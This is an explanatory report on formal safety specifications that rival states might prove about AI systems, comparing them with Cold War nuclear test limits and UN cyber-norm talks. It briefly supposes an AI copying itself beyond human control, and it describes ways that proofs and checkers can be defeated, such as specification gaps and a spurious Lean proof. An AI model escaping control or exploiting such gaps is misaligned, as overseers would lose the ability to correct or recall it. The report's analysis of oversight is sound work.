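# Safety specifications that rival states could agree to prove about their AI systems

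## What a safety specification is and why rivals would need the same one

A safety specification is an exact statement, ideally in mathematical form, of which effects or behaviours of an AI system are acceptable. Engineers have long written specifications for aircraft controllers, compilers and cryptographic code, and in some cases have proved that the finished system meets them, which is called formal verification. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, including those that testers did not think to try but an attacker might think of later.

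Some AI researchers want to apply the method to advanced AI, an idea especially appealing to governments that distrust each other. The United States and China have little reason to take each other's word about how their AI systems will behave, and a valid proof does not require them to. But a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, so two states relying on proofs about each other's systems must first agree on what to prove. A broad specification would raise questions they disagree on, such as what counts as harm and whose orders an AI system should follow.

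### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which rests on three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that uses both to produce evidence that the AI system meets the specification. At best, this evidence is a proof certificate, which anyone can check with a small, trusted program.

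In symbols, let π be the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything it has observed and done so far. Let M be the world model, which takes a state of the world and an action and returns the probabilities of what happens next. Let φ be the specification. The guarantee then has this form:

*Under M, π satisfies φ with probability at least 1 − ε.*

Here ε is the chance of failure the parties will tolerate, and a traditional proof is the case where ε is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues want ε and φ to come from collective deliberation, the way a society decides how often it will accept an accident at a nuclear plant.

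An example shows how much depends on M and φ. A drone approaches a forbidden zone at no more than 20 metres per second, and its controller starts braking to a stop when the boundary is 45 metres away. In the world model M, the drone decelerates by at least 4.5 metres per second squared on all but one approach in 10,000. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so on those approaches it is at most 400/9, or about 44.4 metres. Under M, the controller therefore keeps the drone out of the zone with probability at least 0.9999 on each approach.

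Now suppose that the engineers measured the braking only in calm air. A tailwind cuts the deceleration to 4, so the drone needs 50 metres to stop and comes to rest 5 metres inside the zone, even though every line of the proof is still correct. Or suppose that M is accurate but φ is too narrow. It rules out only the drone itself crossing the boundary, and the operator fits the drone with a small glider to release from outside. The drone stays out, as proved, but the proof does not protect the people inside the zone from the glider.

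Both kinds of failure have already occurred in a real program. Lean is a programming language in which people also write proofs, which a small program called the kernel checks. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, describes how a colleague had Anthropic's Claude convert the widely used compression library zlib to Lean. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for files under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a later test in which a programmer removed the proofs and had another Claude agent attack the code. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the application code. But a malformed 156-byte archive could crash the part that reads archive headers, because φ had a gap: nobody had written a theorem about that part. The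 second flaw was a mistake in M, which assumed that Lean's runtime, the underlying software that every Lean proof relies on, was correct.

Errors in the world model also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model M is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a property proved for n steps under M holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37 percent after a thousand steps. An agreement between states would have to last for years, which means a great many steps. They propose monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a simpler backup when the world stops matching the model.

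Proponents answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that any method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely writes them down. This helps rivals, because each state can dispute an assumption before it signs. The definition also allows a set of world models, so two states that disagree about the world model could demand a proof that holds under both of theirs. That would make the proof harder and the system more restricted, but neither state would have to accept that the other's model is right.

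Disagreement about φ is harder to resolve, since one state's specification may require what the other's forbids. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as a starting point, that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. The definition is mathematically clear, but someone has to choose the default and rank the outcomes. A government that regards uncensored news as normal and one that regards it as a threat would choose differently, and each would get valid proofs that the other considers irrelevant. How to combine the demands of several parties is still a research question, which Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has taken up.

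This is why the specifications that rivals might agree on tend to be narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from Level 0, which means no specification, to Level 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in all contexts. A ban on self-copying or a limit on computing power belongs near Level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally. Critics argue that properties this narrow miss the main risks.

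### Proofs that a rival can check

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed a more radical version. They built on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules and the receiving machine checks the proof before running it. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to the physical world. Chips would not run any program without a valid proof, DNA synthesisers would not operate without one, and a worldwide standard would require manufacturers to build such hardware. They do not expect to prove much about neural networks, because they call the inner workings too messy. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms, and then it or another AI would rewrite them as ordinary code that comes with proofs.

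Their paper calls this the only path to controllable AI, citing Gödel's completeness theorem, under which a statement that is true in every model has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a capable and hostile AI may find that sequence. But the shortest proof of a true property may be too long for anyone to find or store, so the lack of a known proof does not show that a system is unsafe. Even a proof that exists applies to a mathematical description of the machine, which can be wrong in the same way as the model of the drone's brakes.

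The paper does establish that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which is the point that matters most between rivals. Finding a proof means searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, while checking it is mechanical. The verifier for Metamath, one of the older proof systems, takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker. A Chinese ministry could run an American laboratory's certificate through a checker written by its own engineers and confirm that the theorem holds without trusting the laboratory or the AI that found the proof. De Moura similarly argues that a vendor supplying both the AI and the verification has a conflict of interest, and that independent versions of Lean's kernel, written in different languages, can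 check one another.

Checkers do have bugs. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a spurious proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Anthropic's genuine proof runs to 13 million lines. The spurious one exploited a mismatch between a text-handling function's logical definition and its compiled form. The kernel was sound, and Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof included an extra one that amounts to trusting the compiler. States that exchange certificates would therefore need to agree on which axioms a proof may use, and would benefit from running several checkers.

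None of this shows one state what the other is running. In treaties, "verification" has a second meaning, which is the means by which one state checks that another keeps an agreement, whether or not proofs are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues move rather quickly from one meaning to the other. They present certificates as a basis for coordination that needs "minimal trust", and they point to nuclear treaties, which succeeded partly because each party could check that the others' nuclear activities had no military purpose. But inspectors and instruments did that checking at physical sites. A proof certificate is about a program, and it can't establish whether a given data centre runs that program or whether an undeclared second data centre exists.

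Certificates could still reduce the inspectors' work, since they would only have to check that a system is the one the certificate describes, not judge whether it is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro would give even this task to tamper-proof chips, though they list provable tamper detection as an unsolved problem. Secrecy is another obstacle, because checking a proof about a program normally requires the program, and no leading laboratory will hand its best model to a rival state. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it, might get around this if someone can first prove the statement.

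### What people can prove today

Proving ordinary software correct has become much less work within about a year. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof of the operating-system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, and that of the CompCert compiler about 3 person-years. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) notes that the seL4 engineers spent roughly ten times as long on proving as on design and coding. It then reports a small experiment in which several language models proved subtle properties of a decompression table, the sort of work that had made seL4 so laborious, in about 20 minutes each, using a fraction of a 20-dollar monthly subscription. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists much larger projects, including a 91,000-line library on the gaps between prime numbers and a machine-written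 economics corpus of 986,000 lines, and concludes that the open questions are now about cost and governance. According to Lean FRO (2026), Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean have set out to verify the Signal messaging protocol together with its working code.

ImperialViolet also describes an attempt to prove hand-optimised machine code equivalent to its Lean counterpart, in which neither the author nor the models could get beyond tiny functions. In late 2025, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) put the success rate of AI at writing code with proofs at 82 percent in the verification language Dafny but only 27 percent in Lean. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes tasks where a program passes its tests but no prover can determine, within the budget, whether it is correct.

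Neural networks are much harder to verify, because their behaviour comes from learned numbers and there is no human design for a proof to follow. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call their verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A typical specification in the competition requires a network to give an image the same label even if every pixel changes slightly. One benchmark is an aircraft collision-detection network with 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but its specifications concern pixel changes in particular photographs. The benchmark for transformers, the design behind today's language models, uses two image classifiers cut down to two or three layers and around 70,000 parameters, whereas frontier models have many billions. These classifiers label only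 about 60 percent of images correctly.

According to the competition report, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and solved 3,164 questions. Tools are also not yet required to produce a proof when they report that a property is proven, which Ladner and colleagues name as a longer-term goal. Until proofs are required, a state that accepts such a result from a rival has to trust the software that produced it, and certificates should make that trust unnecessary.

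Nobody has a proof of any broad safety property for frontier language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) is typical of the theoretical work, which still consists of matching kinds of transformer to simpler machines that mathematicians understand. The nearest thing to a practical guarantee is in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), which bounds the probability that a model answers a single fixed prompt harmfully. One method is plain sampling. If n sampled answers are all harmless, then with confidence 1 − α the probability of harm is below 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). For 10,000 harmless answers and 99 percent confidence, that is about 1 in 1,900. The paper's new method searches for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. This gives a lower bound that is certain rather than statistical, so it can prove that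 the model is at least that dangerous on that prompt, but it can't prove that the model is safe. Both methods count an answer as harmful if a separate judge flags it, such as a word list or another neural network, and two rival states would be unlikely to choose the same judge.

The way around this is to prove things about the model's surroundings. In guaranteed safe AI, the system inside can be built in any way, as long as nothing reaches the world without the verifier's approval. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest chips that provably work only in a certain location or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These proofs would be about ordinary software and hardware, where AI has made proving easier. Rivals that hope to prove a property soon should choose one they can enforce through the software and hardware around the model.

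### Whether the specification is now the harder part

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. Existing tools check a program against its specification, but *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that they offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what people meant. If the specification is subtly wrong, the result is what *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls an "inconsequential proof". The same paper reports that a team of expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of one key theorem into Lean. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) predicts that human oversight will shrink to checking that the formal statement is the intended one.

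For ordinary software of moderate size, writing the specification is probably now harder than proving that the software meets it. For neural networks, the proof is still out of reach even where the specification is simple. A treaty also makes unclear specifications harder to resolve. An engineer can ask the customer what was meant, but two hostile governments have no common customer, and they may have been able to sign only because a phrase was vague. AI may help somewhat. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to generate cases where two candidate specifications give different answers, and negotiators could argue more usefully over such cases than over definitions.

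Four questions apply to any property proposed for an agreement between rivals. Can anyone state it exactly, without a word like "harm" that each side would define for itself? Can anyone prove it, and if so, about the model or only about the hardware and software around it? Would both sides accept it, given what each would have to give up and reveal? And how could a party meet the wording while defeating the purpose? For example, the theorem about zlib would also hold for a compressor that returned every file unchanged and saved no space. Nobody working on that library had any reason to exploit this gap, but a state that feared falling behind would assign good engineers to find a similar one in a treaty.

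## Nuclear test limits and how rivals agreed on a number

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little, yet they agreed on limits to nuclear testing. A 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. A 1974 treaty limited the yield of an underground test, or the energy it releases, to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1996 treaty open to all states bans any nuclear explosion. Like the parties to an AI agreement, the negotiators had to find wording that both sides would sign and could check, although the test limits did not involve mathematical proofs about the bombs.

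### From a ban by place to a limit by size

The 1963 treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It does not ban underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections for them. Both then moved their testing underground, an early example of states shifting an activity to where a treaty allows it.

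By the early 1970s both countries had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads, so a ceiling on yield would not restrict them much. The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the delegations in Moscow wrote the treaty in about three weeks. The Soviet weapons ministry had wanted a sliding scale that allowed one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on. Timerbaev and his colleagues put the question off, partly because such a complicated scheme would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. They printed the text on treaty paper with a blank space for the number, which they left for Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev to decide.

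Accounts differ on how the leaders chose the number. An American official told Timerbaev that the US military wanted 600 kilotons, that Henry Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, settled on 200, and that Nixon then asked for 150 at the summit. In this account, Gromyko held out for 200 until Premier Kosygin told him to sit down and listen. Timerbaev does not vouch for the story. Van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993) describes the American figure rising rather than falling. The US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the defence secretary insisted overnight on at least 150. In both accounts, military needs and the leaders' wish for a successful summit did more to decide the number than any question of measurement.

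The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage. Large explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could test much bigger devices at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. The limit did not take effect until 1976, which gave the United States time to test new warheads at two to seven times the threshold.

The two sides used the delay to close a loophole. The Soviet Union set off 124 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as creating gas storage caverns, and the U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* acknowledges that a "peaceful" device uses essentially the same technology as a weapon. A companion treaty of 1976, which took a year and a half to negotiate, therefore applied the 150-kiloton limit to each civilian explosion. It also capped groups of explosions at 1,500 kilotons in total and gave the other side's observers access to any group totaling more than 150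 kilotons.

### How one explosion gave two yields

The treaty limited yield, but neither side could measure the other's yields directly. Seismometers abroad record the waves an explosion sends through the Earth, and analysts work back from those in two steps. They first calculate a magnitude:

*m = log(A/T) + C*

Here A is the largest amplitude in the first few seconds of the P wave (the fastest seismic wave), T is the duration of one wave cycle, and C corrects for distance. Analysts then convert the magnitude to a yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known yield, which for the Americans were mostly tests in Nevada.

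Seismologists later published formulas for both countries' main test sites, which Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998) reproduce in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*. With Y as the yield in kilotons, they are:

*Semipalatinsk, Soviet Union: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y*

*Nevada, United States: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y*

Suppose Soviet engineers explode 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.082. An American analyst who applies the Nevada formula solves 6.082 = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y and gets log Y = 2.669, or 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit. Applying the Semipalatinsk formula to a Nevada test underestimates the yield instead. A 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of 5.683, which the Semipalatinsk formula converts to 44 kilotons.

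The difference comes from the rock. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits them strongly. American experts had known of the problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

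Both sides accepted that yield must not exceed 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not specify which formula relates yield to seismic magnitude. In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, they agreed on an exact specification but disputed the world model.

The negotiators had partly foreseen this. A protocol required each side to describe the geology of its test areas and give the yields of two explosions in each, so that the other could calibrate its formula. The two sides were to exchange this data on ratification, but American senators held back, partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. The data that might have eased their doubts therefore stayed secret until June 1988. Many experts questioned how much the data would help, since the protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other reported.

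### Why the accusations lasted until 1990

Once the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for geology. But to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. By the published formulas, the full correction at 150 kilotons is 0.40 of a magnitude unit. With half of that, a legal 150-kiloton test would still be estimated at about 265 kilotons. The formula the government used is classified, so its actual error may have been different. From 1981 to 1990, according to van der Vink and Paine, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

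Officials also misdescribed the random error in seismic estimates. They put it at a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses treated this range as an opportunity to cheat. But a government planning an illegal test of 300 kilotons would have had less than one chance in 40 of a reading at or below 150, and an equal chance of a reading above 600. Each further illegal test would have made exposure more likely.

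Analysts could also have reduced the random error by combining different kinds of seismic wave in the data they already had. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z). Combining two methods that each have a factor of two gives a factor of about 1.6, and combining three gives about 1.5.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. It cited seismologists' estimates for the six largest explosions at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986, which averaged 149.7 kilotons after a fuller geological correction. With a smaller correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but so did about as many American tests by the same method. Sceptics pointed out that the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had grown markedly about two years after the treaty was agreed.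 One innocent explanation mentioned in the study is that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya.

Van der Vink and Paine also argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban, which both administrations opposed. Neither writer was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for an environmental group that favoured a ban. But the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reached the same conclusion about compliance as the study, even though, as a weapons laboratory, it had good reason to want testing to continue.

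### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates of yield with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can calculate the yield from that rate. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3, or about 30 percent, based on four trials in Nevada. *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithim* (Pound and Kent, 1990) later analysed data from forty explosions and put the uncertainty at roughly 26 percent for yields above 40 kilotons.

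CORRTEX also relies on a world model, because its results depend on the surrounding rock. An error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable shifts the result by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that seismic methods would be just as accurate once the Soviet site had been calibrated, and would not require foreign engineers at every test.

In August and September 1988 each government let the other's scientists take measurements at one of its own tests. At the Nevada test, the two CORRTEX recorders gave 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation of the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, the kind of instrument Washington had called unreliable, gave 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department said the test was "in conformity" with the limit, and the American ambassador to the talks said that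 neither side had a problem with it. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, CORRTEX had read 11 to 16 percent high, well within its stated error. On 14 September the Americans used a CORRTEX cable to measure the Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, which gave them their own yield figure to compare with the seismic signal. A later estimate from P waves put that explosion at 112 kilotons.

Talks on new verification rules began in November 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Senate Intelligence Committee records that Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed the resulting protocols on 1 June 1990. The protocols provided for both cable and seismic measurements of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test, so the Soviet Union never tested under the new rules. The Center for Arms Control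 and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment with making ratification possible. The experiment did show that foreign teams could work at a secret site and that both governments could accept a reading over the limit, but the easing of the Cold War probably mattered at least as much.

### A ban on "any" nuclear explosion

Several nuclear powers suspended testing in the early 1990s, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, as the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* records. It forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Unlike a limit of 150 kilotons, a total ban does not require anyone to estimate a yield. But the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, which leaves unclear whether a very small release of energy counts as one.

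Weapons scientists often compress plutonium with ordinary explosives to study how it behaves. The experiment is subcritical if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, so the chain reaction dies out. It is supercritical if each causes more than one, so the reaction grows, but designers can make it stop after releasing less energy than a few kilograms of TNT. During the negotiations, the nuclear powers first sought exemptions to suit their own programmes, ranging from about two kilograms of TNT equivalent for the United States to a hundred tonnes or more for France. A technical definition would have reopened that argument and might have revealed weapon designs.

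In 1995 the United States and France dropped their proposed exemptions and endorsed "zero yield", which the other nuclear powers later supported. Under this interpretation, the treaty bans any supercritical chain reaction, however little energy it releases, but allows subcritical experiments. The interpretation relies on what governments said at the time, because the treaty's text mentions neither "zero yield" nor criticality.

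Other states cannot detect from abroad whether a tiny experiment crosses that line. Khalturin and colleagues derive an upper limit of magnitude 2.45 for a one-tonne explosion in hard rock. A tester can weaken the signal further by setting off the device in a large cavity, which is called decoupling. A fully decoupled nuclear explosion of around 5 kilotons would register only between about magnitude 3 and 3.5. Some mining blasts reach similar magnitudes, although most produce far weaker signals than their size would suggest. The monitoring network built for the treaty is much better than anything available in the 1980s, but it cannot detect an energy release equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT.

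American officials have accused Russia and China of exploiting this gap. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of a secret explosion in June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide its tests. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that President Trump has accused both countries of testing and that both deny it. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment intended to help detect the kind of test that China allegedly conducts.

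In late 2025, Trump ordered the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses the confusion that followed. The order could have meant nuclear explosions or only missile tests, and later statements by senior officials did not settle which. Testing on an equal basis would allow the United States nothing new if Russia and China conduct only subcritical experiments, but it would allow the United States to break the zero-yield standard too if they conduct small supercritical ones.

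An on-site inspection might help, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), counts 179 ratifications and reports that Moscow blames Washington for the delay. Russia itself withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the United States and China have never ratified.

Without a definition, an accused state can deny the charge without saying what it did. A precise definition would solve only part of the problem, because a kilogram-sized explosion would be just as hard to detect. More states may also have signed because the wording was vague, and since 1998 only North Korea has openly carried out nuclear tests.

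### What carries over to AI

If an AI agreement contains a number, the parties should agree on how to measure it and how much error to tolerate, and exchange calibration data when they sign. A ceiling on training compute would need a rule for counting FLOP as much as a figure. If the agreement leaves the method open, each side is likely to choose a cautious one, as the American panel did in 1977, and that will make a compliant rival appear to be in violation.

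A formal specification could not leave a key term undefined, as the 1996 test ban treaty did with "nuclear explosion", because a proof checker rejects undefined terms. Negotiators would have to agree on the meaning before signing, and some states might then refuse to sign. Even with a precise definition, states could still dispute whether the formal term matches what happens in a real laboratory or data centre.

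Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear tests. Seismometers around the world can detect a large underground explosion whether or not the tester cooperates. Training a model or copying its files produces no comparable signal, so outsiders would need access from the start. The superpowers granted each other access only after 25 years of test treaties. A good seismic calibration also remains useful for decades because the rock under Semipalatinsk stays the same, whereas AI methods can change within months.

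An understanding attached to the 1974 treaty allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because a test of 160 kilotons was hardly more dangerous than one of 150. But a single AI system that copied itself beyond human control might be impossible to recall. The superpowers also accepted the 150-kiloton limit when they had little further use for larger tests, whereas the United States and China are still competing to build more capable AI.

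## Rules on online content, where rivals have failed to agree

Governments have discussed at the United Nations since 1998 how states should behave online. The record only partly supports a common conclusion from these talks, that rivals can agree on technical limits, such as a ban on attacking power grids, but not on speech. States with opposed politics have agreed on a few rules about content, and a serious breakdown in 2017 was about military law rather than speech. If the common conclusion is right, an AI agreement should restrict what systems do and leave their political output alone.

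### Information security and cybersecurity

The United States and its allies use the term "cybersecurity" for the protection of computers, networks and the data on them. Russia and China prefer "information security", which also covers the effect of information on people. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional bloc that includes both countries, defined the term in its 2009 *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*. The agreement's definition of "information space" includes activities that affect "individual and social consciousness". The agreement lists as threats both cybercrime and any information harmful to another state's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment", including information that distorts the picture of a state's political system. Under this definition, a foreign article about official corruption could count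 as a security threat in the same way as a computer virus.

The agreement also objects to states that use their dominance in information technology against others, for instance by hiding functions in exported software. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015), an otherwise critical study, acknowledges that this complaint gained credibility in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance.

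In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct to the UN General Assembly (United Nations, *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives*, 2011). States would pledge not to "proliferate information weapons" and to help one another suppress material that encourages terrorism, separatism or extremism, or that threatens the "political, economic and social stability" of other countries. According to Grigsby's *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction* (2015), the United States and many other Western countries dismissed the code as an attempt to justify more state control of the internet.

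The pledge on weapons was as vague as the one on speech, although it looks technical. *Seizing the Diplomatic Initiative to Control Cyber Conflict* (2015) points out that nobody had defined an information weapon. Since people can launch attacks from a laptop, the ban might have covered selling laptops. The pledge also forbade "hostile activities", which a government could take to include hosting an opposition group's website.

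When the sponsors revised the code in January 2015, they deleted the ban on information weapons and kept the controls on content. They probably cared more about controlling content, but the change also shows that a limit on technology can be the first to be dropped if nobody can define what it covers. They also rewrote the clause on human rights. The 2011 version made rights online subject to national law. The 2015 version instead cites the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but McKune notes that it mainly quotes the paragraph allowing governments to restrict expression. Grigsby thought the sponsors were trying to win over middle-income countries, since the revision offered the West nothing new.

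### What the experts agreed in 2015

A separate UN group of governmental experts made more progress. It had members from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, and worked by consensus. Its *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) only "noted" the proposed code and recommended eleven voluntary norms of its own. These include not knowingly letting others use a state's territory for wrongful acts online, sharing information about software vulnerabilities, and helping other states when their critical infrastructure is attacked. All UN member states later reaffirmed the norms, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*.

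Under the norm on critical infrastructure, a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages such infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Rivals did agree to this norm, but it is far from a formal specification. The report does not define critical infrastructure, and invites each state to volunteer its own list of categories. The word "intentionally" could exempt a spy who breaks something by accident. Arguably the norm also permits a state to plant hidden access in a power grid for later use, as long as nothing stops working. The norm also depends on international law, and the experts had not settled how that law applies online.

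The norm protecting computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with cyberattacks, would be easier to make exact. States could exchange lists of the teams' network addresses, and engineers could try to prove that an AI system's gateway never sends traffic to a listed address. But the system could still attack a team through an unlisted intermediate machine, and the list would be useful to an attacker.

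The experts did include speech in one norm, which calls on states to respect UN resolutions on human rights online, including freedom of expression and privacy. Russia and China could accept this because it points to existing texts, which each government already interprets in its own way. A proof needs a single interpretation, so this kind of compromise would not work for a safety specification.

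### Why the 2017 talks failed

In December 2015 the General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote that set up another group, now with 25 experts. The group ended in June 2017 without a report. Its German chair, Karsten Geier, told delegates at the United Nations' *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017) that the experts had largely agreed on threats, on how to carry out the existing norms and on confidence-building measures. "Deep divisions" remained over how international law applies, and several more weeks of informal efforts did not resolve them.

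The dispute was about a single paragraph of the draft, paragraph 34, according to ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*. It covered three subjects:

- self-defence, the right to use force against an armed attack
- countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law, such as hacking back
- humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war

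In 2015 the experts had avoided naming any of these. According to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), they referred instead to an inherent right to "take measures" recognised in the UN Charter, and listed the main principles of humanitarian law without calling them that.

The American expert, Michele Markoff, wanted the new report to be explicit. In her *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* (2017), she accused the objectors of believing that their states could act online without limits. Cuba, the only objector to publish its reasons, argued that the text would treat malicious hacking as equivalent to armed attack and would legitimise war in cyberspace. Russia and China reportedly objected too. Just Security rejects Cuba's legal arguments and suggests that some states wanted to deny the West a justification for striking back. It also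 concedes that a right to retaliate would help countries with weaker technology less, because they can't reliably identify who attacked them.

As in the dispute over what counts as a "nuclear explosion", states accepted vague wording but refused a more precise version. Here they refused mainly because the precise wording affected what their armed forces could do, rather than because of their opinions about speech.

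### Content in the cybercrime convention

The 2024 UN Convention against Cybercrime is a better test, because it will bind the states that ratify it and negotiators had to decide on specific kinds of content. Russia, which had refused to sign an earlier European treaty on cybercrime, started the process. In 2021 it proposed a draft that included crimes related to extremism and terrorism, incitement to subversive activity, and the justification of genocide or Nazism. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* compares that draft with the final text, which contains none of these offences. In a statement to the final session, the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the draft under negotiation left out the most dangerous crimes.

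The convention does criminalise some content. Its eleven offences are mostly technical crimes such as illegal access and interference with data, but they also include child sexual abuse material, soliciting a child for sex, and sharing intimate images without consent. Digital Watch reports that delegates all agreed on the need to criminalise child sexual exploitation. They still argued over wording, especially whether the offence should apply only to people acting "without right", a phrase that can protect people such as police officers who handle the material as evidence.

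Negotiators also removed drug trafficking, arms trafficking, counterfeit medicines and copyright violations from the Russian list. The United States and Russia both outlaw drug dealing, so removing an offence does not prove that states disagree about whether it is wrong. Western governments and human rights groups wanted a narrow treaty, partly because the convention gives police new ways to obtain data from abroad.

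Those police powers may still cover extremism offences. States can request electronic evidence about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in both countries. Two governments that imprison people for "extremism" can therefore help each other even if no other state accepts their definition. A state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for political opinions. Iran, with support from Russia and others, tried and failed to delete that protection and two clauses on human rights. More than 100 countries voted against deleting each of the human rights clauses.

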